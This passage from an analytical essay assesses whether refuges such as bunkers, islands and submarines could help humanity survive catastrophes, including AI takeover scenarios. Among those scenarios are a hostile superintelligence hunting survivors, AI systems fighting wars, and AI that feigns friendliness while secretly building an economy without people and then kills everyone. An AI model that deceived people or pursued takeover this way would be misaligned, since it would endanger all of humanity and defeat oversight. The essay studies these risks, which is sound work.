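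Hanson argues that an immortal institution or program doesn't necessarily have stable values. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever in principle, but in practice it "rots". This is a good objection to the idea that immortality is enough to keep values stable, but a weaker objection to *AGI and Lock-in*, which proposes specific ways to prevent drift. Software usually rots because people alter it, or because the systems around it change while it stays the same. A regime that controlled both the software and those systems could slow the rot, though it would need to keep its hardware, its maintenance robots and all their software working together for a very long time.

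Identical copies could also fail together. Comparing copies corrects random errors, but it can't correct a flaw they all share, because every copy would give the same wrong answer. One undiscovered security hole could let an attacker into the whole system at once. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about defense, because an attack that would do limited damage in a decentralized world might be disastrous in a centralized one.

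If shared flaws and misread goals together ended such regimes at a rate of 0.1% to 1% a year, the average regime would last between 100 and 1,000 years. Nobody can estimate the true rate, because no such regime has ever existed. But for lock-in to last millions of years, these failures would have to be thousands of times rarer than the rates assumed here, or become rarer as the regime learns from them.

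Natural disasters are a much smaller threat. Toby Ord puts the natural existential risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An AI civilization might be even safer. Ordinary epidemics wouldn't affect it, and it could use nuclear power when volcanic ash or dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun. It would still need working factories to replace what it lost, and it would have to leave Earth within about a billion years, before the brightening sun made the planet uninhabitable.

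The end of a regime might not give people their influence back. Another AI or dictator could take over the same machines, much as new emperors took over the Chinese state. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of China's emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, half of them within about 10 years. Yet rule by emperors lasted more than two thousand years, despite periods of division. People might also have lost the skills to govern themselves by the time the regime fell, and if it had killed everyone, no one would be left to regain influence.

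## What can refuges survive, and for how long?

Most research on refuges concerns nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. A refuge that saved very few people might still be worthwhile if they made it possible for humanity to recover.

### The case for refuges

Robin Hanson's argument starts from the sizes of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, according to Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the chance that an event's severity *S* exceeds some level *s* roughly follows a power law:

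P(*S* > *s*) = *k* × *s*^(−α)

If α is large, very big disasters almost never happen. If it is below 1, most expected deaths come from the largest events. Hanson reports a value of 0.41 for deaths in wars, so a war ten times deadlier is only about 2.6 times rarer.

Refuges could help in the largest disasters only if some people are much harder to kill than others. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, a disaster would nearly always leave either many survivors or none. Under that assumption, Hanson extends a power law for past wars to much larger ones and estimates a chance of extinction of about 1 in 1,000 a year. If vulnerability varies widely, the chance that fewer than 100 people remain is only about 1 in 500,000 a year. Refuges would add to this variation by making a few people very hard to kill. These figures are only illustrative, since no past war killed most of humanity and researchers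 dispute how far such power laws apply.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, writes that 100 survivors might need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but that this would be a small setback compared with extinction.

In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) proposes underground refuges as a barrier against extinction, including from causes that nobody has thought of. The idea comes from engineers, who add safety barriers because complex systems fail in ways nobody foresaw. In a medieval fortress, for example, attackers who crossed the moat still faced high walls and soldiers with boiling oil. About 150 people would live in each refuge at all times, and a new group would replace them every year or so after a few weeks in quarantine. A refuge that stood empty until an emergency would be much less safe, because people rushing in might bring a disease with a long incubation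 period.

### Beckstead's three conditions

Nick Beckstead is more skeptical. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that:

- a global catastrophe will happen
- people in the refuge will survive it
- they will be able to help civilization recover when survivors elsewhere could not do so alone

The refuge helps only if all three conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that their chances are 10%, 50% and 2%, each assuming the previous ones hold. The refuge would then matter in one case in 1,000. It would be very expensive if judged only by the people it saves inside, but might still be cheap given that it could make future generations possible.

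Beckstead calls a catastrophe "overkill" if it would also kill the people in refuges. Examples include a physics accident that destroyed the planet and, in Beckstead's view, runaway AI. An "underkill" catastrophe leaves enough people, resources and skills elsewhere for civilization to recover without a refuge. Beckstead puts earthquakes in this group, although Hanson had treated them as a possible threat to most of humanity. Hanson's power law predicts earthquakes that can't happen, because rock breaks before it can store the energy for one much stronger than magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size in Chile in 1960 came nowhere near a global catastrophe.

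Refuges also help little if the environment stays damaged for too long, as it might after extreme climate change or a nearby supernova.

Beckstead found only two scenarios in which people in refuges might be the sole survivors, and doubts both. One is an engineered pandemic, but it would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. There is no public record of anyone building one, and it would probably not spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone. Turchin and Green think Beckstead underestimates both dangers, because new technology could make them much more likely. For example, an attacker might release several engineered diseases at once.

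Beckstead thinks refuges have more potential to help in food crises and social collapse. A refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's food, but people elsewhere might fight over the rest, or divide it so evenly that nobody had enough. A secret refuge could save its food for a few people, though an armed group that seized a grain store could do the same.

### Bunkers, islands, submarines and space settlements

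*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes the ideal refuge as having surface independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Its occupants could avoid both the catastrophe and any hostile survivors, but the refuge would have to supply its own air, water, food and power.

The entries in this table are rough, and most of the costs date from 2014 to 2017.

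| Refuge | Isolation | Surface independence | Endurance | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker | Moderate; other survivors may find it | Possible with a reactor and indoor farming | Months for most shelters, decades for Jebari's design | About 150 in Jebari's design | $2–20 billion for Jebari's design |
| Remote island | Good against travelers, fairly good against fallout, poor against birds | None | Indefinite if people can farm and fish | Dozens to millions | Low if people already live there |
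| Submarine | Very good; it can hide and move | Good while supplies and parts last | Months today, perhaps five years after a refit | About 155 | $0.1–1 billion to refit an old one |
| Moon or Mars settlement | Almost complete | Requires self-sufficiency, which nobody has achieved | Indefinite if self-sufficient | At least 80 | $700 billion or more |

Most existing bunkers fall far short of surface independence. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, but according to a 2011 report that Beckstead cites, its bunkers hold 4.5 months of food. Jebari's refuge would supply its occupants for decades, so they would have to grow food under lamps powered by a small nuclear reactor. Almost all of that power would end up as heat, and rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometer of depth, so a sealed bunker could become too hot to live in. Baum and colleagues suggest piping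 the heat into groundwater or building the refuge in ice.

Jebari based the cost of a refuge on that of an Ohio-class submarine, an American missile submarine priced at $2 billion, and allowed for one costing ten times as much. Replacements for those submarines now cost around $10 billion each, so the $2 billion figure looks out of date.

A refuge in space would be far more expensive. Jebari scaled up a $35 billion estimate for a four-person Moon base to 80 people, which gives $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year to run it. Cheaper rockets have since cut transport costs, but nobody has built a space habitat that can do without supplies from Earth. The International Space Station has relied on deliveries for more than 25 years. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would pay for anyway.

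### Islands

Islands offer little protection from explosions or giant waves, but people can stay on them for as long as they can feed themselves. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green therefore think islands suit long but fairly weak catastrophes, while bunkers and submarines suit short, intense ones. During the 1918 flu pandemic, quarantine prevented any flu deaths in American Samoa and New Caledonia.

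One of Turchin and Green's preferred sites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with no airport and about 45 people at a research station. It is 3,000 kilometers from Réunion, the nearest sizable settlement they mention. It has no large trees for building ships, so survivors might never be able to leave. Birds can reach it easily, as Turchin and Green warned, and the H5N1 strain of bird flu arrived there in 2024.

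A larger island could preserve much more of modern society. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island states in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020). In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), they identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, these five could produce at least 2,200 calories per person per day. In Boyd and Wilson's preliminary figures, Australia could feed about 85 million people besides its own population.

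Feeding people is easier than keeping an industrial society going. New Zealand relies on other countries for fuel and machine parts, and it closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Boyd and Wilson warn that without trade the country could fall back to something like 18th-century farming. New Zealanders might then survive for generations but be able to do little to rebuild the rest of the world. Even Australia, which *No Place to Hide?* rates as resilient to the widest range of hazards, would need trade.

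COVID-19 was a mild test of large refuges. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) distinguishes closed refuges, which allow no contact with outsiders, from open ones, which allow some. By mid-January 2022, Western Australia had officially recorded 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 255 in the United States. China had recorded 0.39, although outside observers suspected undercounting. China has land borders with 14 countries, so a pandemic refuge doesn't have to be small or an island.

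These refuges didn't last. Western Australia relaxed its border controls in March 2022 and China gave up its controls that December, and the virus then spread widely in both. By then they had vaccines, so the delay saved many lives. With no vaccine or treatment, the delay might only have postponed the deaths. Both places could also trade with a world that was still working, which might not be possible in a worse pandemic.

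### How long a submarine could last

A nuclear submarine can make oxygen and fresh water from the sea, which also carries away its reactor's heat. Turchin and Green consider turning an Ohio-class submarine into a refuge for its usual crew of 155. It was designed for 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, so removing them would free up 1,416 tonnes for food, medicine and equipment. If each person used 5 kilograms a day, the supplies would last:

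1,416,000 ÷ (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days, or five years

Carrying 300 people would cut this to about two and a half years. Using only 3 kilograms a day would stretch it to more than eight years for the usual crew. But Turchin and Green think the submarine could last only about five years without an overhaul in port, because the hull corrodes, sea life builds up on it, and parts fail.

No crew has tested anything close to this. Turchin and Green give three months as the longest known time underwater. British submarines have since made patrols of more than six months, but their crews still had a working port to return to.

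A cheaper option is to put seeds, books, survival equipment and more women on submarines that already patrol the oceans. Turchin and Green estimate that this could create 20 to 60 refuges, although each would last only a few months. The submarines would still be warships, so in a war an enemy might try to sink them.

### Impact and contamination

Turchin and Green divide many catastrophes into an impact stage and a contamination stage. The impact stage is the violent beginning, such as the explosions in a nuclear war or the waves after an asteroid strike. In the contamination stage, radiation, disease or other lasting effects keep the surface dangerous. A strong hull is most useful during the impact stage. To outlast the contamination stage, a refuge needs enough supplies and a way to clean what people bring inside.

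Refuges need endurance because some hazards take years to fade. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that smoke from a nuclear war can stay in the stratosphere for several years because no rain falls there to wash it out. If we assume, for illustration, that the amount of smoke halves every three years, it would still fade faster than the radioactivity of cobalt-60, the material in a cobalt bomb, which halves every 5.26 years.

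| Time in the refuge | Smoke remaining | Cobalt-60 radioactivity remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 94% |
| 5 years | 31% | 52% |
| 20 years | 1% | 7% |
| 50 years | Almost none | 0.1% |

People who left an ordinary shelter after six months would find conditions almost unchanged. A submarine crew could wait out the worst of a nuclear winter, but would then have to find somewhere with little radioactive cobalt. Only people in a refuge with decades of supplies could wait for the cobalt to decay. The duration of a disease is less predictable, and a virus might persist in animals indefinitely.

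Combining refuges would help with both stages. Turchin and Green suggest giving each submarine a "port island" with docks, stores and fertile land. The crew could stay underwater during the impact stage, then move to the island when it was safe and use the submarine's reactor for electricity.

### How many people are enough?

Hanson assumes that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living near one another. Turchin and Green use a rule from ecology that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. A submarine crew of 155 falls between the 50 and 500 thresholds.

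The balance of men and women matters almost as much as the total. With *M* men and *F* women who have children, geneticists estimate the effective size of a population as:

*N* = 4 × *M* × *F* ÷ (*M* + *F*)

A crew of 150 men and 5 women would have an effective population size of only about 19, compared with about 155 for an evenly split crew. Women have served on American submarines since 2011 but are still a small minority. Frozen sperm and embryos would add genetic variety, as long as the freezer kept working and someone on board could perform fertility treatment.

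Hanson and Jebari also cite genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 or 80 people settled the Americas and Polynesia. But these studies estimate the number of people who left descendants, so the actual groups were probably larger. They also cover only groups that succeeded. An earlier population on Pitcairn, in the Pacific, died out before the ancestors of today's islanders arrived.

Recovery would be slow even if the group survived. Turchin and Green think reaching a million people would take nearly 300 years in the best case. Starting from 155 people, this would require growth of about 3% a year, a rate only the fastest-growing countries reach today. Hanson expects population and productivity to return to today's levels within 20,000 years.

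Researchers also disagree about who and what should go into refuges. Turchin and Green want books, seeds, tools and equipment for starting a settlement. Hanson thinks 100 people could not keep machines running or use much of the knowledge in the books, and would rather fill refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Beckstead replies that many people with those skills would probably survive elsewhere.

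### Life inside a refuge

Conflict could ruin a refuge even if it had plenty of supplies. Turchin and Green find it reassuring that navies select and train their crews well and have no known cases of mass psychosis on board. Experiments with longer isolation have had mixed results. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, an artificial ecosystem in Arizona. They went hungry and ran low on oxygen, and Jebari notes that they reported depression and split into factions. Six men later completed Mars-500, a 520-day simulated space mission.

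These volunteers all knew when they would get out and that their families were still alive. People in a refuge after a catastrophe might know neither, so they would probably be under more strain than the volunteers were.

Jebari recommends that a refuge have gardens, exercise, useful work and plenty of space. It would also need rules for opening and locking its door, since one person who went looking for relatives could let in an infection. Jebari suggests requiring a majority vote to open it, or a temporary lock that closes after a warning sign such as a stock market crash. But markets often crash without a global catastrophe, and people locked in by a false alarm might stop trusting the system. Rotating the occupants every year would let researchers test such rules before a catastrophe.

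### Would a refuge add much?

Beckstead mainly doubts the last of the three conditions. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, as in RAND's pandemic example, the 800,000 or so survivors would include many farmers and hunters, and most of the world's buildings, tools and mines would remain. A refuge for 155 people would increase the number of survivors by about 0.02%.

The people in a refuge might still be unusually well organized, with food, equipment and a range of skills in one place. Beckstead considers this one of the best arguments for refuges, but notes that survivalist communities could have the same advantages.

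Turchin and Green reply that scattered survivors could organize themselves around a refuge. They worry that people elsewhere would live by looting and forget how to make anything new, whereas a well-run island would keep its schools going. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, it was sometimes cheaper to sell a factory for scrap than to restart it. This is a good reason to think a refuge could speed up recovery, but a weaker reason to think recovery would fail without one. Russia's industry eventually largely recovered, though it could trade with the rest of the world.

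They also dispute Beckstead's view that few catastrophes fall between underkill and overkill. Asteroids about 10 kilometers across are roughly 30 times rarer than those about 1 kilometer across, and 100-kilometer asteroids are 30 times rarer still. If refuges helped only with 10-kilometer impacts, about 97% of all these impacts would be underkill, 3% would be in the useful range, and 0.1% would be overkill. Among impacts large enough to threaten humanity's survival, refuges would help in about 30 out of 31.

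The calculation is a fair reply to the idea that any catastrophe bad enough to make refuges useful would probably destroy them. But it assumes that refuges would prevent extinction in every impact in the useful range, which Beckstead doubts. Turchin and Green themselves guess that submarine refuges would have only a 1–10% chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the event. The pattern may also not hold for deliberate attacks, because an attacker, unlike an asteroid, can try to reach everyone.

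## Would a refuge work against an AI catastrophe?

The usual answer is no. Beckstead groups runaway AI with alien invasion because either would be a powerful hostile force that could easily destroy people in refuges. Turchin and Green want to use submarines as refuges, but they call malicious superintelligence "always overkill" and expect 20th-century machines to offer little protection against it. Some people who have planned new refuges aim them mainly at "non-agentic" risks, meaning hazards that can't plan or pursue anyone.

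Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a similar answer in 2023, when an interviewer asked whether he was worried enough about AI to have a bunker. "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," Altman replied, according to Business Insider.

### The overkill argument

This answer assumes that the AI can kill people inside a refuge, wants them dead, can outlast their supplies, and is willing to search for them. If each of these four premises had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

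A refuge wouldn't necessarily work in the other 59% of cases. An AI that never looked for survivors could still ruin the air and farmland they would need when they came out. The argument also doesn't cover catastrophes in which AI helps people kill one another and then plays no further part.

Whether an AI would be willing to search for survivors is especially uncertain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that killing everyone would guarantee that people could never threaten the AI again. But the tournament forecasters who compared remote villagers to raccoons thought a few scattered survivors would be too harmless to be worth finding.

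### An AI-assisted pandemic

A small group of terrorists might use AI to design a disease and then die of it themselves. Nobody would be left to hunt for survivors, so a refuge would only have to keep the disease out.

A shelter that keeps out germs may be fairly cheap. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article by the journalist Rob Price, describes the plans of an AI safety researcher whom Price calls Henry. Henry's shelter was a tent made for growing plants, with several high-grade filters stacked over the air intake. A fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air blows out through any leak and germs can't drift in. Henry expected to spend less than $10,000, including three years of food. The company Fonix sells a ready-made version for $39,000.

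A HEPA filter, the type Henry chose, stops at least 99.97% of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. Two in a row would in theory let through fewer than one in 10 million. Doors and supplies are more likely to be the weak points than the filters. Four people using 4 liters of water each a day would need about 17.5 tonnes over three years, so they would probably need a well or clean rainwater. The fan would also need its own power source once the grid failed.

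Henry would have to enter the refuge before catching the disease. This might be possible in an outbreak that made people ill quickly, but a stealth pandemic would require a permanently occupied refuge like Jebari's.

In one scenario by Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and releases a disease that kills most people within months. Three years of food might be enough for people in a refuge to outlast the deaths, but the company's staff and robots might control the world by the time they came out. If animals still carried the disease, survivors would need a vaccine or treatment before they could safely leave.

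Beckstead doubts that people in refuges would be a pandemic's only survivors, but they might be the only ones able to rebuild an advanced civilization. The historian Joel Mokyr argues that modern technology depended on a particular culture of science and industry, which might never have developed outside Europe. If Mokyr is right, isolated peoples could keep the species alive for thousands of years without industrializing. Beckstead thinks this may be the most plausible way for a refuge to matter after a period of intense destruction, but adds that people who knew Western science might also fail to rebuild.

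### A system that runs down

A refuge could also outlast a robot revolt that ended when the machines ran out of power. Turchin and Green suggest that submarines could wait it out in deep, remote parts of the ocean. A concrete shelter with a few months of food might be enough for most people, since household robots and cars can't break through thick walls. Military drones could do more damage, but they would also run short of energy and explosives.

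An AI might kill a refuge's occupants without sending robots if it could reach the electronic controls for the doors, ventilation or reactor. Turchin and Green recommend limiting the internet connection of a submarine used as a refuge.

Survivors could restart the danger if they switched on old computers that held dormant copies of the AI. Computers stored in the refuge and never connected to the old networks would be safer. But a refuge could store only a limited number, so avoiding all other computers would slow the rebuilding.

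### An AI that ignores people

An AI that took no interest in people could be harder to survive than a short attack. In another scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gradually become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels. Some regions fill with pollution that is toxic to people but not to machines. Most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

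Anyone with five years of supplies would outlive most other people, but would emerge to a planet without farms. A refuge would only delay death unless the machines stopped expanding, left the Earth, or set aside enough land for people. If none of these happened, the occupants would have to produce all their own food, air and spare parts indefinitely, which no refuge has ever done.

Turchin and Green say refuges are no use if the biosphere is badly damaged and doesn't recover within 10 to 50 years. They think a submarine could survive a brief rise in surface temperatures to 50–70°C, because the deep ocean would stay cool for years. But heat from a growing industrial economy would last as long as the industry did, and the crew would eventually need land.

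### A war between AIs

People might also die in a war between AI systems that weren't hostile to humans. Critch and Tsimerman imagine countries that program fleets of drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a "red line". Each counterattack crosses another line, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak. The drones keep fighting while the people they were meant to defend die out.

A refuge would need to be far from anything the two sides wanted to destroy. Government bunkers would be poor choices because their locations are often known, and naval submarines would be targets too. An uninhabited island or a clearly civilian submarine might be safer. Its supplies would have to last until one side won or both ran out of weapons, which could take days or many years.

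After the war, the survivors would still have to live with the winning AI. Those in refuges might have a good chance if it had killed people only because they were in the way. But if it saw them as a future threat, they would face a hostile AI that no longer had a rival to distract it.

Competition between AI systems might protect people better than a refuge would. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that it could restrain AI systems even if they are misaligned, greedy and stronger than people. If people can move between territories, an AI that takes too much from them will lose them to a rival, just as competition between governments can limit taxes.

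This protection works only for people who can move and have something worth taking, so it wouldn't help a group sealed in a bunker. It would also fail if robots made human work worthless, or if the rivals agreed to divide the world between them.

### The chance of staying hidden

To survive a hostile AI that lasts, people must be inside the refuge in time, stay unfound, and emerge into a habitable world:

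P(success) = P(inside in time) × P(unfound) × P(habitable world)

Suppose that the AI finds a given refuge at a constant rate *h* per year, so the danger of discovery is the same at every moment. The chance of staying unfound for *t* years is then:

P(unfound) = e^(−*ht*)

At a rate of 10% a year, the chance is 61% over five years and 0.7% over fifty. If people also had a 50% chance of getting inside in time and a 50% chance of emerging into a habitable world, their overall chance of survival would be about 15% for a five-year stay and 0.2% for a fifty-year stay. The rates in this table are illustrative.

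| Yearly rate of discovery | Unfound after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 10% | 61% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.005% | Practically zero |

Staying longer could improve the chance of emerging to a habitable world, for example by giving radioactivity time to decay. But at a discovery rate of 10% a year, even raising that chance from 50% to 100% would not justify staying fifty years instead of five. The AI might also get better at searching. If the discovery rate started at 10% a year and doubled every five years, the chance of staying unfound for ten years would be 11%, compared with 37% at a constant rate.

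Many refuges would help in theory. At a discovery rate of 10% a year, about 100 independent refuges would give an even chance that at least one stayed hidden for fifty years. They probably wouldn't be independent, though. One builder's records could reveal several sites, and a sensor that could find one submarine could probably find others of the same type.

The rate would depend on how hard the AI searched. Suppose underwater drones travel at 10 kilometers an hour and detect any submarine within 1 kilometer on either side. Each drone would cover about 175,000 square kilometers a year. The oceans cover 361 million square kilometers, so about 200 drones searching at random would find a given submarine at a rate of roughly 10% a year. With 2,000 drones, the submarine would have less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for five years. Real oceans are harder to search, but an AI with its own factories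 could build far more drones.

### Concealment, remoteness and harmlessness

People on online forums have suggested surviving an AI catastrophe by hiding, moving far away, or being too harmless to bother with. Each might work against some AI systems, but these strategies can conflict with one another and with the purpose of a refuge.

A refuge is hard to keep secret even from other people. The US government hid a bunker for members of Congress under a hotel in West Virginia for about 30 years, until a journalist exposed it. Beckstead notes that other bunkers may still be secret, so this example doesn't show how often they are discovered. An AI could search old satellite images, building permits, phone records and equipment orders, many of which would date from before anyone knew they had to hide. If it had no robots, it could pay people to look for the refuge.

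Hiding would also make it harder to learn when the danger had ended. Turchin and Green want a submarine crew to use satellites, drones and contact with other survivors to decide when to land. After an AI attack, a radio message could reveal the crew's position, and the reply might come from a machine pretending to be a survivor. Turchin and Green suggest painting the submarine yellow and having it broadcast a signal so that navies don't mistake it for a warship, but the crew could switch the signal off to hide.

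Forum writers suggest living at sea, or on land without valuable minerals, because an AI would have less reason to go there. This might work well against an AI that stopped growing, but it would gain little time against one whose industry doubled every year. At that rate, machines that started with 1% of the world's land would take all of it in less than seven years, and half of it in the final year. A community on the land least useful to the machines might survive only about a year longer than one on average land.

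Being harmless to an AI may not protect survivors. The argument that it would is that a god wouldn't bother to kill ants, but people often kill ants just because they are nearby. To be safe, survivors would have to be useful to the AI, or so hard to remove that the effort would outweigh what the AI gained. Harmlessness is more promising against an AI that kills people only to stop them from building a rival.

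But a refuge is supposed to help civilization recover, and the scientists, technical books and nuclear reactor that make it useful for this would also make it more threatening to an AI than a fishing village. A refuge full of subsistence farmers, as Hanson proposes for other reasons, might be safer from an AI, but it would take far longer to restore an industrial society, and the AI might return once that society began making computers.

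### Refuges in gradual catastrophes

A refuge would help little in a gradual catastrophe. Beckstead left slow cultural changes out of the analysis, including totalitarian rule and a fall in birth rates that ends in voluntary extinction. Beckstead excluded them because they aren't naturally called catastrophes and because refuges would do little about them. Gradual disempowerment seems to fit the same description, although it would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent.

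People in a gradual decline would not know when to go inside. Suppose a decline lasts 20 years, a crisis is equally likely in any of those years, and a refuge holds five years of supplies. Someone who could use the supplies only once and had no better information would have a one-in-four chance of being inside when the crisis came. In a decline without a crisis, there would be no right time to enter.

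People in a refuge also wouldn't know when to leave. They could use instruments to check whether radiation had faded or the air was free of a disease, but they couldn't measure from inside whether people had regained their influence. Waiting there wouldn't end society's dependence on AI either.

Isolation would make matters worse by removing people who might have changed the outcome. People in a refuge can't strike or easily take part in politics, and the people most worried about AI would probably be the most likely to move into one. Suppose 52 out of every 100 voters want stricter limits on AI, and five of those 52 move into refuges and stop voting. Supporters would then have 47 of the remaining 95 votes and would lose.

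The refuge would still depend on the society outside. A government that no longer needed its citizens could tax the refuge, seize it, or cut off its supplies. If a totalitarian regime controlled the rest of the world, a free settlement could give people an outside comparison they would otherwise lack, but the regime would have a strong reason to destroy it.

People might not notice any danger until it was too late. Critch and Tsimerman describe a world in which AI systems win a war and then make life pleasant for the survivors, some of whom fall in love with them. Meanwhile, the systems privately build an economy that can run without people. When it is ready, they kill everyone and use living things as fuel and building material. Most people would have had years to enter a refuge but no apparent reason to do so.

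A refuge could be more useful if a slow decline ended in a sudden collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm". If the refuge were permanently occupied, nobody would have to decide when to enter, and it might keep some people alive through blackouts, riots and war. But it would have to stay stocked and staffed for decades beforehand, while the institutions that paid for it grew weaker.

### Private bunkers and fear of AI

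Wealthy people have built or considered many shelters, but there is less evidence that they did so because of AI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the clearest connection when he told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to excerpts from Karen Hao's book reported by Fortune (2025). He said governments would want the technology and the scientists who built it would need protection. A bunker makes more sense against that danger than against a hostile superintelligence.

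Altman said in 2023 that he had "structures" but not a bunker. He later said, in a conversation about war, that he had reinforced concrete basements (Ammon News, *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*). RBC's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026) reported that he was stockpiling weapons, gold and medicine. The New Yorker published a similar list in 2016, so the RBC report isn't good evidence of a new response to AI.

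Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai will include a shelter with its own energy and food, according to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* Zuckerberg denied that it was a doomsday bunker. Workers on the site had to sign agreements not to discuss it, but the public still found out, another sign that such places are hard to hide.

The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees were scouting remote properties for private refuges. But Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, said discussions of a refuge took place early in the company's history and stressed that they were about possible purchases, not completed ones.

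The most ambitious idea came from foundations linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. The Korea Daily reports that they discussed buying Nauru, a small Pacific island country, and building shelters there for a catastrophe that killed between 50% and 99.99% of people. They never carried out the plan. Even if 99.99% of people died, enough would survive elsewhere that the shelters might have added little. Nauru also imports most of its food.

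The market for luxury bunkers was already growing before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Business Insider reports that one builder, Rising S, had sold 232 high-end bunkers by 2021, 200 of them ordered in the previous five years. Futurism links a more recent wave of preparations to fear of AI, but buyers interviewed by the writer Douglas Rushkoff had various fears, including pandemics, nuclear war and an uprising against the rich, according to The Independent.

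Most private bunkers would also make poor refuges for humanity. They hold too few people to restart a population, and their owners usually live elsewhere. Rushkoff doubts that they would protect even their owners, because sealed ecosystems are fragile and contamination could get in. He calls successful preparation "a team sport". Larger commercial shelters would be more suitable. Beckstead reports that one company designed shelters for 8 to 200 adults that would last between six months and five years. Five years could be long enough to outlast many pandemics or a robot revolt, but not an AI that kept searching for survivors.

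### Comparing the scenarios

The entries in this table are rough judgments. They assume that the refuge is well built and that, where possible, people are inside before the danger reaches them.

| Scenario | Active danger | Value of a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic with no surviving attacker | Months to years, or longer if animals carry the disease | High for the people inside, if they have filtered air and enough supplies |
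| Robot revolt or other limited system | Days to months, though dormant copies could last for decades | High during the attack; survivors would also need clean computers |
| War between AIs | Until one side wins or both run out of weapons | Moderate during the war, then dependent on the winner |
| Slow decline that ends in a sudden collapse | Years of erosion, then months or years of crisis | Moderate, if people have kept the refuge stocked and occupied |
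| AI that ignores people but uses up their environment | As long as its industry keeps growing or polluting | Low; it delays death unless the industry stops or spares some land |
| Hostile superintelligence that searches for survivors | No built-in limit | Very low, and lower with each year of searching |
| Gradual disempowerment | As long as people depend on AI and cannot revise the arrangement | Almost none; it may reduce people's influence |
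| Lock-in under an AI or a dictator | Centuries or longer | Almost none, unless the refuge is beyond the regime's reach |

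## What preparations suit slow or persistent catastrophes?

Refuges offer little protection against a slow decline or a hostile AI that persists. Preparations for these dangers have to protect whole societies, either by preserving people's ability to take back work from AI systems or by helping societies withstand switching those systems off.

### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defense against extinction. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or prevent a recovery. Let *c* be the chance that a hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that it then ends in extinction:

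P(extinction) = *c* × *g* × *e*

If *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 20%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Halving any of the three would halve that chance, so it makes sense to spend money on whichever is cheapest to halve. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, almost nothing could keep the damage local, so it is better to invest in deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

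A hostile AI could raise *e* toward 100% because it could anticipate people's survival plans. The formula covers only extinction, not gradual disempowerment, but the layers still apply to disempowerment if resilience includes the ability to regain influence. The table's entries are rough judgments.

| Onset | Active danger | Example | Layers that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Short | A robot revolt that runs out of power | Prevention and resilience; response only if it is automatic or very quick |
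| Fast | Long | A takeover by an AI with its own industry | Mostly prevention; response until the AI can do without people |
| Slow | Short | Years of erosion, then a brief crisis | All three, with response during the erosion and resilience in the crisis |
| Slow | Long | Gradual disempowerment | Prevention and response, while people can still reverse the change |

The right preparation also depends on how a danger grows. An epidemic spreads in many small steps, so people get several chances to stop it, and early action helps far more than late action. A takeover might grow in one or two large leaps, which would leave few chances to respond, but blocking a single leap could be enough. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the danger must not be able to disable the response, so a plan for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

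### Keeping a slow decline reversible

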